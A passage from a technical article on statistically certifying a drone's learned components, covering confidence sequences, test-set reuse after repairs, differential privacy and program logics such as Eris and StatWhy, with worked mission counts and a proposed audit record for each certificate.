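To get an interval instead of a yes-or-no answer, the verifier bets separately against every possible value of q and keeps the values it has not rejected. Kueffner and colleagues show that these values form an interval whose endpoints are quick to compute. The predictions may change as data arrive. One of their methods predicts the average so far, and another updates a prior distribution over the possible probabilities.

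Any prediction that uses only past data gives valid intervals, but a poor one requires more samples. If the prior treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the drone's component needs about 641,000 failure-free missions. Kueffner and colleagues chose this prior to avoid fitting the method to their benchmarks, and they note that a prior based on knowledge of the system may do better.

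Their new method, the value test, bets on all the successors of an action together. If each of 50 successors had its own interval, each interval would get only a fiftieth of the action's confidence budget. The value test instead rejects whole probability distributions and calculates the lowest and highest values that the remaining ones allow. In tests on single distributions with up to 50 successors, it was always among the best methods. Because it doesn't estimate each probability separately, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that had used their whole confidence budget on a single check of the data.

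### First over actions, then over time

The old loop divides δ among the rounds, then divides each round's share among the transitions. Kueffner and colleagues reverse this order by giving each state-action pair a fixed share of δ and building a confidence sequence from that share.

Each combination then has its own sample count. When a run passes through a state, the verifier updates the sequence for the action it tried there and can use the new bounds immediately. The bounds for a rarely tried action don't lose confidence while the verifier collects samples elsewhere. The verifier can also use the current bounds to steer the next run towards the parts of the model that matter most. This doesn't bias the estimates, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on why the verifier chose that action.

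The drone's developers can use the same order, first giving each of the 30 certificates a δᵢ of 1/3,000 and then spreading that δᵢ over time. They can then keep testing the detector without affecting the other 29 certificates.

With an intersection–union test, the verifier can give every certificate the full 1% even if the tests have no fixed length, as long as each test limits its total error over all looks to 1%. The capital in the bet described above then has to reach only 100 instead of 3,000, which takes about 154,000 failure-free missions. The verifier still can't use a fresh 1% at every look, because a single bad component could then pass at any look that happened to be favourable.

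### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on models from standard benchmark collections, including network protocols and a version of Pac-Man. They ran each method ten times per model, stopped any run after 120 seconds, and counted the samples the method needed to reach a set precision. Before the comparison, they checked their tool against a separate implementation and tested whether the intervals were correct as often as promised.

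For each model, they divided each method's sample count by the best method's, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. The table shows some of these scores.

| Method | How it spends δ | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues, corrected | Halved in each round | 50 |
| Old loop with Hoeffding | Halved in each round | 22 |
| Old loop with Clopper–Pearson | Halved in each round | 19 |
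| Old loop with Clopper–Pearson | Shares proportional to 1/i² | 5.9 |
| New order with Clopper–Pearson | Halved at each look, with growing gaps | 1.6 |
| New order with the value test | One bet per action | 1.3 |

The headline result is that whichever method was best on each model needed, on average, 50 times fewer samples than Ashok and colleagues' method, but a user can't know in advance which method will be best. The value test alone needs about 38 times fewer. Most of that reduction comes from better schedules and intervals within the old loop, since the fourth method in the table needs only about 4.5 times as many samples as the value test. Timeouts also affect the scores, because the evaluation counts each one as twice the worst result for that model.

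The savings varied widely between models. On the manymecs model, the value test needed about 400,000 samples and the corrected older method 1.9 million, only about a fivefold reduction. On evade-mdp, whose actions have almost three successors on average, the value test needed 317,000 samples, compared with 10 million for the older method and 1.3 million for the bet with a uniform prior.

The value test timed out on one model, a random grid. Clopper–Pearson intervals at widely spaced looks did best there, with about 143,000 samples. Kueffner and colleagues also report that their implementation of the value test is sometimes numerically unstable, although they round in the safe direction. Not every confidence sequence is efficient, and one based on Hoeffding's inequality scored 11, worse than three versions of the old loop.

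Runtime mattered less than the number of samples. Each method could handle thousands of updates per second, and in real applications collecting a sample usually takes much longer than analysing it.

The benchmark targets were far less precise than a safety proof needs. The strictest was 5 percentage points and the loosest was 90, while the drone's whole failure budget is 0.1 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality would be at an even greater disadvantage for such rare failures, but the comparison doesn't show how the value test would perform against Clopper–Pearson.

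All these methods also require the verifier to observe the exact state of the system and the transition probabilities to stay constant. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. If the drone's motors wear out during a long test, the transition probabilities differ between early and late flights, and a confidence sequence calculated from all the flights no longer has its guarantee.

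## What happens when a failed component is repaired and tested again?

Repairs can undermine a proof even if every test uses new data. Suppose each of the drone's 30 components has an unsafe first version, which passes its test by luck with probability 1%, the full confidence budget. If it fails, the developers replace it with a safe version, which passes a second test on newly recorded missions. Eventually all 30 components have passed. If the tests are independent, the probability that the drone still contains at least one unsafe version is

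1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

For a single fixed drone, the undivided 1% would have been enough, because all 30 unsafe versions would have had to pass for the proof to be false. With repairs, the drone is made of whichever versions passed, so the proof is false if even one unsafe version passes by chance.

One way the developers can correct this is to keep old passes and divide the confidence budget δ among all the tests they might run. With k components and up to m versions of each, there are up to km tests, so each test gets δ/(km).

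Alternatively, the developers can retest all k components on new data in every round and accept the drone only if all of them pass in the same round. The component versions are then fixed before the new data arrive, so each round is an intersection–union test, and the developers need to divide the budget only among the m rounds.

With ten rounds, keeping old passes allows each test an error probability of 1/30,000, which requires about 309,000 failure-free missions per round. Retesting everything allows each test an error probability of 1/1,000, which requires about 207,000 missions. But retesting makes it harder for a good drone to pass. A component that fails once in 3 million missions is 100 times better than its bound and passes the shorter test 93% of the time. Yet 30 such components all pass in the same round only 13% of the time. If the developers keep old passes, each component has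 to pass only once.

### Counting transcripts

New recordings are expensive, so the developers may want to reuse the old ones. Suppose a detector fails on 24 of 240,000 held-out missions. The developers study those 24 and retrain the detector until it handles them. It is now certain to pass the same test, although it may fail as often as before on new missions.

How much harm reuse can do depends on what the developers learn from the data. The transcript is the full record of what the held-out data revealed to them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a bound that depends only on the number of possible transcripts. Suppose there are N of them, and any fixed bad version passes with probability at most β. Then

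P(the developers submit a bad version and it passes) ≤ N · β.

The proof uses the union bound again. Before anyone draws the data, we can list the version that the developers would submit after each possible transcript. The list has N entries and doesn't depend on the data. If the developers submit a bad version and it passes, then at least one bad version on the list has passed, which has probability at most Nβ. If the developers also make random choices, the argument applies to each outcome of those choices, provided the choices are independent of the held-out data.

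Suppose the developers learn only whether the whole proof passed, and they stop at the first pass. Before each round, the only possible transcript is one in which every earlier round failed. So over m rounds they can submit at most m different drones, all of which we could list in advance. Each round gets δ/m, as with new data, so ten rounds need only one set of 207,000 missions. But the developers don't know which of the 30 components to repair.

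If they learn which components failed, each round reveals 30 bits. After nine rounds there are up to 2²⁷⁰ possible transcripts. The number of missions for the tenth round is then

(ln(1/δ) + 270 · ln 2) / ε ≈ 5.75 million.

This count allows the developers to change any component after any round. If they leave a component alone once it has passed, it will pass again on the same recordings, so its later results add no information. The transcript then records only the round in which each component first passed. Before the tenth round, each component has either first passed in one of the nine earlier rounds or not passed yet, which makes ten possibilities. This gives at most 10³⁰ transcripts, or about 2¹⁰⁰, and the requirement falls to 2.21 million missions.

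The saving is much larger if each repair depends only on the component's own result. Each component then has at most ten possible versions, because its team submits a new one only after all earlier ones have failed. The 30 components together have at most 300 versions, so each test gets δ/300, and 309,000 missions are enough for all the tests. For this to hold, the team that repairs the detector, for example, must not find out whether the landing-site classifier passed, and a repair must leave the other components' inputs unchanged.

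The table compares these rules for ten rounds, with δ = 1% and a failure bound of 1/30,000 for each component.

| Data | What the developers learn | Error probability per test | Missions for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New in each round, everything retested | Everything, after each round | 1 in 1,000 | 2.07 million |
| New in each round, old passes kept | Everything, after each round | 1 in 30,000 | 3.09 million |
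| One set | Whether the whole proof passed | 1 in 1,000 | 207,000 |
| One set | Each team learns its own component's result | 1 in 30,000 | 309,000 |
| One set, passed components left alone | Which components failed | 1 in 10³² | 2.21 million |
| One set, any component may change | Which components failed | About 1 in 10⁸³ | 5.75 million |

Reusing data is therefore worse than collecting new data if it reveals too much, which with ten rounds means more than about 10 bits per round. New data also let the engineers study every failure in detail, because they no longer need the old recordings for validation. If they watched the failed missions in a set they intended to reuse, there would be so many possible transcripts that the bound would be useless.

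### Test sets that expire

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built this kind of counting into a tool, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. Continuous integration means running automatic tests whenever a developer submits a change to a program, and their tool does this for learned models. A user sets a condition, for example that the new model must be at least one percentage point more accurate than the old one, and the tool returns a pass or a fail.

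It calculates the size of the test set for H submissions from what the developers will learn:

- If a third party receives the results and the developers never see them, each test gets δ/H.
- If the developers see every result and continue after passes as well as failures, there are up to 2^H sequences of results, and each test gets δ/2^H.
- If every submission gets a new test set, each test gets δ/H, but the user has to supply H test sets.

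Suppose the tool has to estimate a model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with δ = 0.01% and 32 submissions. By Hoeffding's inequality, one reused test set needs about 63,000 labelled examples if results are hidden and about 157,000 if they are visible. A new test set for each submission would require about 2 million in total. Reuse with visible results needs far fewer examples here because each submission reveals only one bit. With a tolerance of five percentage points, 6,279 examples are enough for visible results. Renggli and colleagues also describe special methods for common conditions, which reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100.

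When the test set reaches its limit, the tool prompts for a new one and can release the old one to the developers. In another mode, the developers see the results until the first pass, or the first failure, and then need a new test set. By the transcript count, stopping at the first pass should require only δ/H per test. For 32 versions of the drone, with the whole proof tested each time and δ = 1%, this means about 242,000 missions. If the developers kept using the same data after a pass, they would need about 804,000.

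A project may also run many tests of which only a few fail, for example after small software updates. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method limits how many failures it will report. With 1,000 tests and at most five failures, there are about 8 trillion possible transcripts instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For the drone, this reduces the missions from about 21 million to 1.2 million.

### Differential privacy

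Instead of limiting how many answers are possible, the developers can add random noise to each one. Differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists originally developed to protect personal data, measures how much the noise hides. It requires that no single record has much influence on the answer. Let S and S′ be two data sets that differ in one record. A randomized algorithm M is differentially private with parameters a and b if, for every set O of possible answers,

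P(M(S) is in O) ≤ eᵃ · P(M(S′) is in O) + b.

When a and b are small, the answers have almost the same distribution for S as for S′. The literature calls these parameters ε and δ, but they are unrelated to the failure bound and the error probability.

This also limits overfitting. Suppose the developers choose a new detector after seeing only private answers. If we had replaced one held-out recording with a new one before they asked their questions, they would have chosen each possible detector with almost the same probability. The detector must therefore do almost as well, on average, on a new recording as on a held-out one.

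The guarantee still holds after any further processing, so the developers can use the answers however they like. It also holds under repeated use. If each of k answers has privacy loss a, the total loss is at most ka. If we accept a slightly larger b, the total grows roughly in proportion to a√k, which is much smaller than ka for large k, because the losses partly cancel out.

Transcript counts and privacy can be combined using approximate max-information, a quantity that Dwork and colleagues define and measure in bits. If the answers have at most c bits of it, an event with probability β on fresh data has probability at most 2^c · β, plus a small correction, on the reused data. The bits and the corrections add up over successive answers, so a project could release some exact pass/fail results and some noisy measurements.

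### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues use differential privacy in an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developers have full access to a training set but can query the held-out data only through the algorithm. Each query is a function that gives every recording a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the detector fails on it and 0 otherwise. The developers want to know its average over all future missions.

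The algorithm starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget of B corrections. It draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, and proceeds as follows:

1. It adds noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each question, it calculates the average on the training set and the average on the held-out data.
3. It adds fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two averages.
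4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with noise of scale σ, uses up one correction and draws new noise for T.
6. When it has used all B corrections, it stops answering.

When the training average is about right, the developers learn only that it is. They learn more about the held-out data only when they have overfitted the training set, and the budget limits how often this can happen.

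The theorem covers m questions, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of the true average as long as the training average has been wrong by more than τ/2 on fewer than B questions. Up to a constant factor, the number of held-out records required is

(ln(m/δ) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/δ)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the data set, while the number of corrections can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

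To show what can go wrong without such protection, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst building a classifier. The training set and the held-out set each had 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes. The labels were assigned at random, independently of the attributes, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in both. The analyst then built the classifier by combining the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlation in the training set.

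With ordinary use of the held-out data, this classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on both sets, but it was no better than guessing on new data. When the analyst checked the correlations through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold of 4 percentage points. In a second simulation, 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout. Both simulations used less noise than the theorem requires, so they are evidence about typical behaviour but don't confirm the guarantee.

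### How many questions one data set can answer

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved the bounds for private answers. Suppose an analyst asks k questions, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers, and every answer must be within α of the truth. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the required numbers of records are:

| Method | Records needed |
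|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance, exact averages | 1/α² |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | k/α² |
| Adaptive questions, noise, earlier bound | √k/α^2.5 |
| Adaptive questions, noise, Bassily and colleagues | √k/α² |

In the worst case, answering with exact averages therefore takes as many records as using a new data set for every question. This case is easy to construct, because an analyst who has seen the averages for about α²n random questions can combine those questions into one whose average on the n records is wrong by α. The simulated analyst used the same method.

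Bassily and colleagues prove that if an algorithm is private enough and its answers are close to the averages in the data, the answers are also close to the true averages. Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor that has access to the true distribution, runs many copies of the analysis on separate data sets and picks the worst answer. The monitor gets information about the data only from the private answers, so its choice is private too, and even the worst answer cannot be far from the true average.

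*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive questions from n records. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to a constant times n², which is close to what private algorithms can achieve. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

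Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the true distribution and asks questions that gradually reveal which records the algorithm holds. The method comes from fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to trace an illegal copy to the customers who leaked it. Encryption stops the algorithm from using what the questions reveal about other possible records. Once the analyst knows which records the algorithm holds, they can easily ask a question on which those records are unrepresentative. If each record has about n² binary attributes, even unlimited computing power doesn't help the algorithm.

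These limits hardly matter for the drone's developers, whose problem is the accuracy of the answers. They are not adversaries who know the true distribution, and they would ask about 300 questions (one for each component in each of ten rounds), far fewer than n², which is about 58 billion for 240,000 missions.

### Noise and rare failures

An error of 1 percentage point is harmless when a classifier's accuracy is 80%. But the drone's components may fail on at most 1 mission in 30,000, or 0.003%, so an answer is useful only if its error α is no larger than that. At α = 1/30,000, the factor 1/α² is 900 million, over 4,000 times the 207,000 missions that transcript counting can require. For 300 questions, Bassily and colleagues' bound gives about 16 billion missions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With its stated constants, the Thresholdout theorem requires about 16 trillion missions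 even with a budget of one correction, although Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, these guarantees require more data than necessary for rare events. If a failure occurs once in 30,000 missions, the standard deviation of a mission's outcome is about 0.006, but the noise has to be large enough to hide any change between 0 and 1.

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduce this problem by adjusting the noise to the standard deviation that they observe for each question. They add a minimum amount of noise so that a question with no observed variation is also protected. For n records and k adaptive questions, let

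t² = √(2k · ln(2k)) / n.

Each answer's error is divided by either t times the true standard deviation or t², whichever is larger. The largest of these ratios is at most 4 on average.

For a failure probability near ε, the standard deviation is about √ε. The error is then comparable to ε when t² is comparable to ε, so the number of missions needed grows like √k/ε instead of √k/ε². For 300 questions, ignoring constant factors, this gives about 1.9 million missions, which would be competitive with using new data.

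However, the theorem limits only the average error, while the drone's safety proof requires a guarantee with 99% confidence. Markov's inequality provides one by multiplying the error bound by 100, so keeping the error within ε takes about 300 billion missions. An earlier algorithm by the same two researchers has a guarantee that holds with high probability. Its bound includes an unstated constant, but even if that constant were 1, the algorithm would need about 45 million missions for the drone and would use less data than new recordings only after about 3,000 rounds.

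Differential privacy can also protect the zero-failure test directly. Under a theorem that Dwork and colleagues restate for the case b = 0, an event with probability β on fresh data has probability at most 3√β on the reused data if all earlier answers together have privacy loss at most √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). This event can be a bad component passing with no failures, so the developers don't have to estimate a small probability to within a fixed error.

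Suppose the developers ask one private question, repair a component and then run one zero-failure test on the same data. With δ = 1%, the test needs 342,000 missions, and the question may have a privacy loss of at most 0.0041. If the answer is a failure count, the noise required typically changes the count by about 245. A component exactly at its bound fails only about 11 times in 342,000 missions, so the developers learn almost nothing from the answer.

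Transcript counting gives them a better answer from less data. If they learn the exact number of failures, with anything above 99 reported as 99, there are only 100 possible answers. The test then needs

ln(100/0.01) · 30,000 ≈ 276,000 missions.

Limiting the number of possible answers works better than adding noise when there are only a few rounds of repairs and failures are very rare. Noise is more useful when developers ask thousands of questions and can tolerate errors of about a percentage point.

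### Reuse in practice

Reusing test sets has often done much less harm than these worst cases suggest. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the long-used image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that slight differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop, and that the ranking of the models hardly changed. Roelofs and colleagues checked about a hundred machine-learning competitions against fresh data and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason may be that models for the same benchmark make similar predictions, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues, so that a thousand submissions amount to far fewer separate attempts. *Overtuning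 in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of tuning runs. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and chose the settings, such as the learning rate, that did best on the test set. This inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 cases in their main comparison the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. These results are good reasons to trust a ranking of image classifiers, but they don't support a certificate for the drone. The studies chose among general settings or whole models, while an engineer who repairs a detector works on the particular recordings where it failed. They also measured accuracy in percentage points, and an error of 0.1 percentage points is 30 times the failure bound of each component.

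## Can a proof checker keep these accounts?

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms. Suppose the drone's developers enter "the detector fails on at most 1 mission in 30,000" as an axiom. The checker accepts it whatever its source, and neither the error probability δ nor the data behind it appears in the theorem. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so it could count the 30 certificates, but it could add up their error probabilities only if the proof included them.

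### Adding failures along a program

Hoare logic, a classical method for proving programs correct, states what must hold before a program runs and what will hold afterwards. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, add a number to these statements. Their judgement

⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

means that if Φ holds before program c runs, then Ψ holds afterwards except with probability at most β. The conditions Φ and Ψ don't mention probability. "The estimate is within 1 metre of the cable" is an ordinary statement about one state of the program, and the index β limits how often it may be false.

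The sequence rule adds the indices of consecutive steps. For the drone that must stay 2 metres from a cable, the steps could be:

| Step | Required before | Holds afterwards | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Nothing | The estimate is within 1 metre of the cable | 1/30,000 |
| Plan | The estimate is accurate | Also, the path stays 4 metres from the estimate | 0 |
| Fly | Both of these | Also, the drone stays within 1 metre of the path | 1/30,000 |

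The three conditions in the last state imply a distance of at least 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 metres. The logic allows us to replace a final condition with anything that follows from it, so we get

⊢_{1/15,000} detect; plan; fly : true ⟹ the drone stays at least 2 metres from the cable.

Other rules cover branches and loops. Only one branch of an if-statement runs, so the statement gets the larger of the two branches' indices. A loop that runs at most k times gets k times the index of its body. Barthe and colleagues also translate their judgements into ordinary Hoare logic. The translation adds a variable that starts at 0 and grows by the failure probability of each random step, and the proof must show that its final value is at most β. An existing program verifier could therefore do the addition.

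However, a judgement has to hold for every starting state that satisfies Φ, while a certificate describes an average over missions. Suppose the wind is part of the state, and on 1 mission in 100,000 it is so strong that the drone always leaves its path. The controller's certificate can still be true, but the flying step is certain to fail if it starts in such a wind, so its index would have to be 1.

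The developers can avoid this by treating the whole mission as one random step that draws a complete flight from the operating distribution. All 30 certificates are then judgements about the same step. The logic's conjunction rule adds their indices, which gives 1/1,000. ScenicProver's contracts on traces have the same form.

### Error credits

*Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) makes the index part of the conditions. Its logic, Eris, lets a precondition include an error credit of size ε, which allows the program to crash or return a wrong result with probability at most ε. A proof can split a credit into smaller ones, use one on a risky step or save it for later, but it can't use the same credit twice. Aguirre and colleagues checked all their results in the proof assistant Coq.

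The main gain is that the size of a credit can depend on what happens in the program. Suppose fog occurs on 1 mission in 100, and a landing procedure fails on 1 in 1,000 foggy missions and 1 in 100,000 clear ones. With the union bound logic's rule for branches, landing gets an index of 1 in 1,000, the drone's whole failure budget. In Eris, the proof can divide its initial credit between the two cases, as long as the average over the random outcome equals the initial amount. The landing then needs a credit of only

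0.01 · 1/1,000 + 0.99 · 1/100,000 ≈ 1/50,000.

Aguirre and colleagues give a similar example with a loop. A program draws a whole number from 0 to K, each equally likely, and repeats a risky operation that many times. If each repetition needs a credit of ε, Eris requires εK/2 in total, because the average number of repetitions is K/2. A bound based on the longest possible run would be twice as large.

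Credits also make proofs easier to reuse. A standard library function that applies an operation to every item of a list needs only its usual proof, which doesn't involve probabilities. If the operation can fail, the user adds a credit for each item to the precondition, and the same proof still works. When a data structure's later operations are riskier, as in a table that fills up, a proof can require the same amount of credit for each operation and save the early operations' surplus for later ones.

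### Validation as a program

Both logics cover randomness that arises while a program runs. The validation data were drawn before the mission began, so neither logic accounts for them unless the developers also describe the validation. In the union bound logic, each kind of random step needs an axiom for how often a condition fails. For noise from a known distribution, the axiom follows from a formula. For the detector, the axiom is the certificate without its δ.

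To keep δ, the developers can write a second program that describes the validation. It starts with fixed components and fixed failure bounds, draws the held-out missions, runs the 30 tests and accepts the drone if all of them pass. The developers then have to prove that if the program accepts the drone, every component meets its bound. The components' true failure probabilities are unknown but fixed, so this condition is either true or false in each state. The index β is now the probability of drawing data that lead to a false acceptance, so it accounts for the confidence budget.

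If the proof treats the 30 tests separately, the conjunction rule adds their error probabilities. But the proof can also use the fact that the judgement must hold for each starting state separately. The components are fixed in each state, so the argument for the intersection–union test applies, and the index is only 1% when every test uses an error probability of 1%.

The validation and the mission should stay separate programs, because the sequence rule would otherwise merge their budgets into a single figure of 1.1%.

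Barthe and colleagues allow a program to call external procedures, whose code the proof can't use and whose answers may depend on everything they have received so far. The engineers who repair a component can be treated as such a procedure, which receives test results and returns a new version. If the program draws new missions after each repair, the rule for loops adds up the error probabilities of the tests in all rounds. If it reuses the old missions, the axiom for the test no longer applies, because it requires the component to be chosen before the missions are drawn. The proof then has to cover every version that the engineers might have returned, as in transcript counting.

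An external procedure has its own memory and can't read the main program's. The engineers therefore learn exactly what the program passes to them, and a reader can find it in the program text.

Barthe and colleagues use this feature to verify differentially private algorithms that answer a series of questions, where each question may depend on earlier answers. One of these algorithms, Sparse Vector, reports which answers lie above a threshold. Barthe and colleagues prove that its reports are accurate for the data set it holds. For a certificate, the reports must also be accurate for future missions, which requires a further theorem like the one Dwork and colleagues prove for Thresholdout.

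*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes statistical inference in a safety proof for a running system. A shield monitors a learned controller and overrides actions that might be unsafe. The proof leaves some quantities unspecified, such as wind strength, and holds as long as the shield's current bounds on them are correct. The system infers tighter bounds from its measurements while it runs, so the shield can permit more actions. Each inference uses part of an error allowance, and the probability that the proof's guarantee fails is at most the total used.

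For the inspection drone, such an allowance could belong to either budget. If the drone infers the bounds again on every mission, an unlucky set of measurements affects only that mission, so the allowance counts against the failure budget. An allowance of 1/3,000 would use a third of that budget. If the whole fleet keeps the bounds permanently, one unlucky set affects all later missions, so the allowance counts against the confidence budget.

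### A logic with a test history

The validation program above is safe only if it contains every test that the developers ran. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) builds a record of the tests into the logic. Every program state includes a test history, which lists every test run on each data set, including repetitions. Running a test adds an entry, and the program cannot change the history in any other way.

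The logic describes a test result as a statistical belief. To believe a claim with a p-value of at most ε means to know that at least one of three things is true:

- the claim holds;
- the sample was unrepresentative by bad luck, to a degree that the p-value ε measures;
- the data did not come from a population that meets the test's requirements.

A certificate means that at least one of three things is true: the detector meets its failure bound, the developers drew unusually easy missions, or the missions were not independent draws from the operating distribution. The p-value limits only the probability of the second.

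A belief also requires the history to contain exactly the tests that belong to the claim. A program might run two tests and report only the smaller p-value. Kawamoto and colleagues show that the logic can't justify this value, because the proof would need a history with one test and the history still contains both. The logic does justify concluding that at least one of the two claims holds, with a p-value of at most the sum α₁ + α₂.

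Under this requirement, the developers can't state a belief about the detector alone after the drone's 30 tests, because the history also contains 29 other tests. They have to state a belief about the combination. The proof needs all 30 components to meet their bounds, so it depends on the logic's rule for claims joined by "and".

### The rule for joint claims

For two claims joined by "and", the rule gives a p-value of at most min(α₁, α₂), the smaller of the two claims' p-values. Kawamoto and colleagues illustrate it with three drugs for high blood pressure. Drug 1 is a combination of drugs 2 and 3, and researchers want to know whether its effect differs from that of each of the other two. They compare it with drug 2 and, if the p-value is below 5%, also with drug 3. Suppose the p-values are 1% and 60%. The rule then gives the belief that drug 1 differs from both, with a p-value of at most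 1%, although the second comparison provides almost no evidence of a difference.

The problem lies in the definition of the combined test, which assumes that both null hypotheses are true, meaning that both components of the drone are bad. The probability that two bad components both do at least as well as observed is at most the smaller p-value. But the joint claim is also false if only one component is bad. If the other is very good, its small p-value is not evidence that the bad one is good. The joint claim therefore needs the larger p-value, by the argument for the intersection–union test.

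The table compares the possible rules for two components, each of which must pass at 1%.

| | Both pass | One fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate p-values | 0.4% and 0.6% | 0.4% and 60% |
| Smaller p-value | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Larger p-value | 0.6% | 60% |
| Sum | 1.0% | 60.4% |

If 29 of the drone's components are excellent and one is bad, the smallest of the 30 p-values is almost certain to be below 1%. Even if all 30 components are exactly at the edge of being bad and the tests are independent, the smallest p-value is below 1% about 26% of the time. In both cases, the largest p-value has at most a 1% chance of being below 1%. The sum is also safe because it is never smaller than the largest p-value, but 30 p-values of 1% add up to 30%.

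Kawamoto and colleagues attribute their rule to statistics textbooks. A joint claim needs no correction, but every test has to pass. The logic's soundness theorem doesn't reveal the problem, because it shows only that the rules agree with the definitions, including the definition of the combined test. Replacing the minimum with the maximum would repair the rule.

### StatWhy

Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga (2024) turn the logic into a tool, StatWhy, which they presented at the verification conference CAV in 2025. A programmer writes the analysis in OCaml and adds the conditions that must hold before and after it. StatWhy uses the verification platform Why3 to generate the statements that must be proved, then passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver can't prove one, the tool shows the programmer where the proof failed.

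In one example, a program uses a t-test, which compares an average with a given value and requires normally distributed data. Verification fails if the programmer leaves out that requirement. The tool also checks whether the program uses the right kind of t-test for paired or independent data, equal or unequal variances, and differences in one or both directions. It can't establish that the population is normally distributed, and it assumes that the test functions work correctly.

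StatWhy catches the most familiar multiple-comparison error, which is testing one claim on two data sets and reporting the smaller p-value. It rejects a program that does this and accepts one that reports the sum of the two p-values. It also checks that a program adds the p-values for claims joined by "or".

For claims joined by "and", StatWhy takes the smallest p-value, as the logic does. *User Documentation for StatWhy v1.4.0* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga) includes a program that compares three groups in pairs and reports the smallest of the three p-values for the claim that all three pairs differ, and StatWhy verifies it. The tool rejects the smaller of two p-values as evidence for one claim but accepts the smallest of three as evidence for a stronger claim. Until this changes, the drone's developers should not rely on its result for a joint claim.

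Verification is fast enough to be practical. On a laptop, it took about 9 seconds for programs that combined 2 to 10 hypotheses, and the time hardly grew with the number of hypotheses. The slowest multiple-comparison program, which compared seven groups in 21 pairs, took 16.4 seconds. Kawamoto and colleagues did not report times for as many as 30 hypotheses, a number they would consider unusual in practice.

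Version 1.4.0, whose manual dates from 2026, adds a connection to Why3-py, a related tool for Python programs, and methods for combining p-values from several studies. The tool supports the binomial test, which covers the zero-failure test as a special case, and verifying a program that uses the binomial test takes less than half a second. The 2024 paper leaves interval estimation, which would cover bounds such as Clopper–Pearson, to future work. The tool can therefore describe the drone's tests of fixed failure bounds, but not a proof that adds up bounds calculated from the data.

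The tool also doesn't store all the information the drone's proof needs. In the manual's examples, the record includes each test's name, claim and p-value, but not its data set. A checker can sum the p-values without information about which tests shared data. But to judge whether a repaired detector is being tested on recordings that were used before, it needs a record of which recordings each test used.

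A more serious limit is that the record starts empty every time. The programmer states as a precondition that no earlier test has taken place, and the tool assumes this is true. Developers could run ten versions of a program, delete nine and submit the one that passed. The submitted program would be correct but have a false precondition.

### A record for each certificate

To prevent this, the record must outlast any single program. For each certificate, a checker would need the claim, the data set, the date the developers finalized the claim, the share of δ the test uses, and the results already disclosed from the same data.

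Suppose the detector has failed twice and its third version is now ready. Its team has learned only the detector's own results, and the project allows ten versions of each component. The entry might look like this:

- **Claim:** detector version 3 fails on at most 1 mission in 30,000.
- **Data set:** held-out set A, with 309,300 missions.
- **Date fixed:** 4 May, one day before the test.
- **Error probability spent:** 1/30,000.
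- **Already disclosed:** versions 1 and 2 failed, with no further details.

Software can recalculate the test from this entry. A component that fails on exactly 1 mission in 30,000 completes 309,300 missions without a failure with probability just under 1/30,000, so the sample is large enough. Software can also confirm that the project's 300 shares add up to 1%. It should include the shares of failed tests, because those tests could also have passed a bad component.

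Much of the remaining checking relies on cryptographic fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is altered. If an outside service records dated fingerprints of the detector and the claim, the developers can't later replace either one unnoticed. The drone can also check before take-off that it carries the version of the detector that passed.

| Entry | What software can verify | What rests on trust |
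|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tested version is the one that flies, and the failure bounds fit the failure budget | The test counts as a failure everything that would violate the premise |
| Data set | The file is unchanged and large enough | The missions are independent, match operation and have correct labels |
| Date fixed | The developers registered the claim before the recorded test | Nobody used the data to choose the claim earlier |
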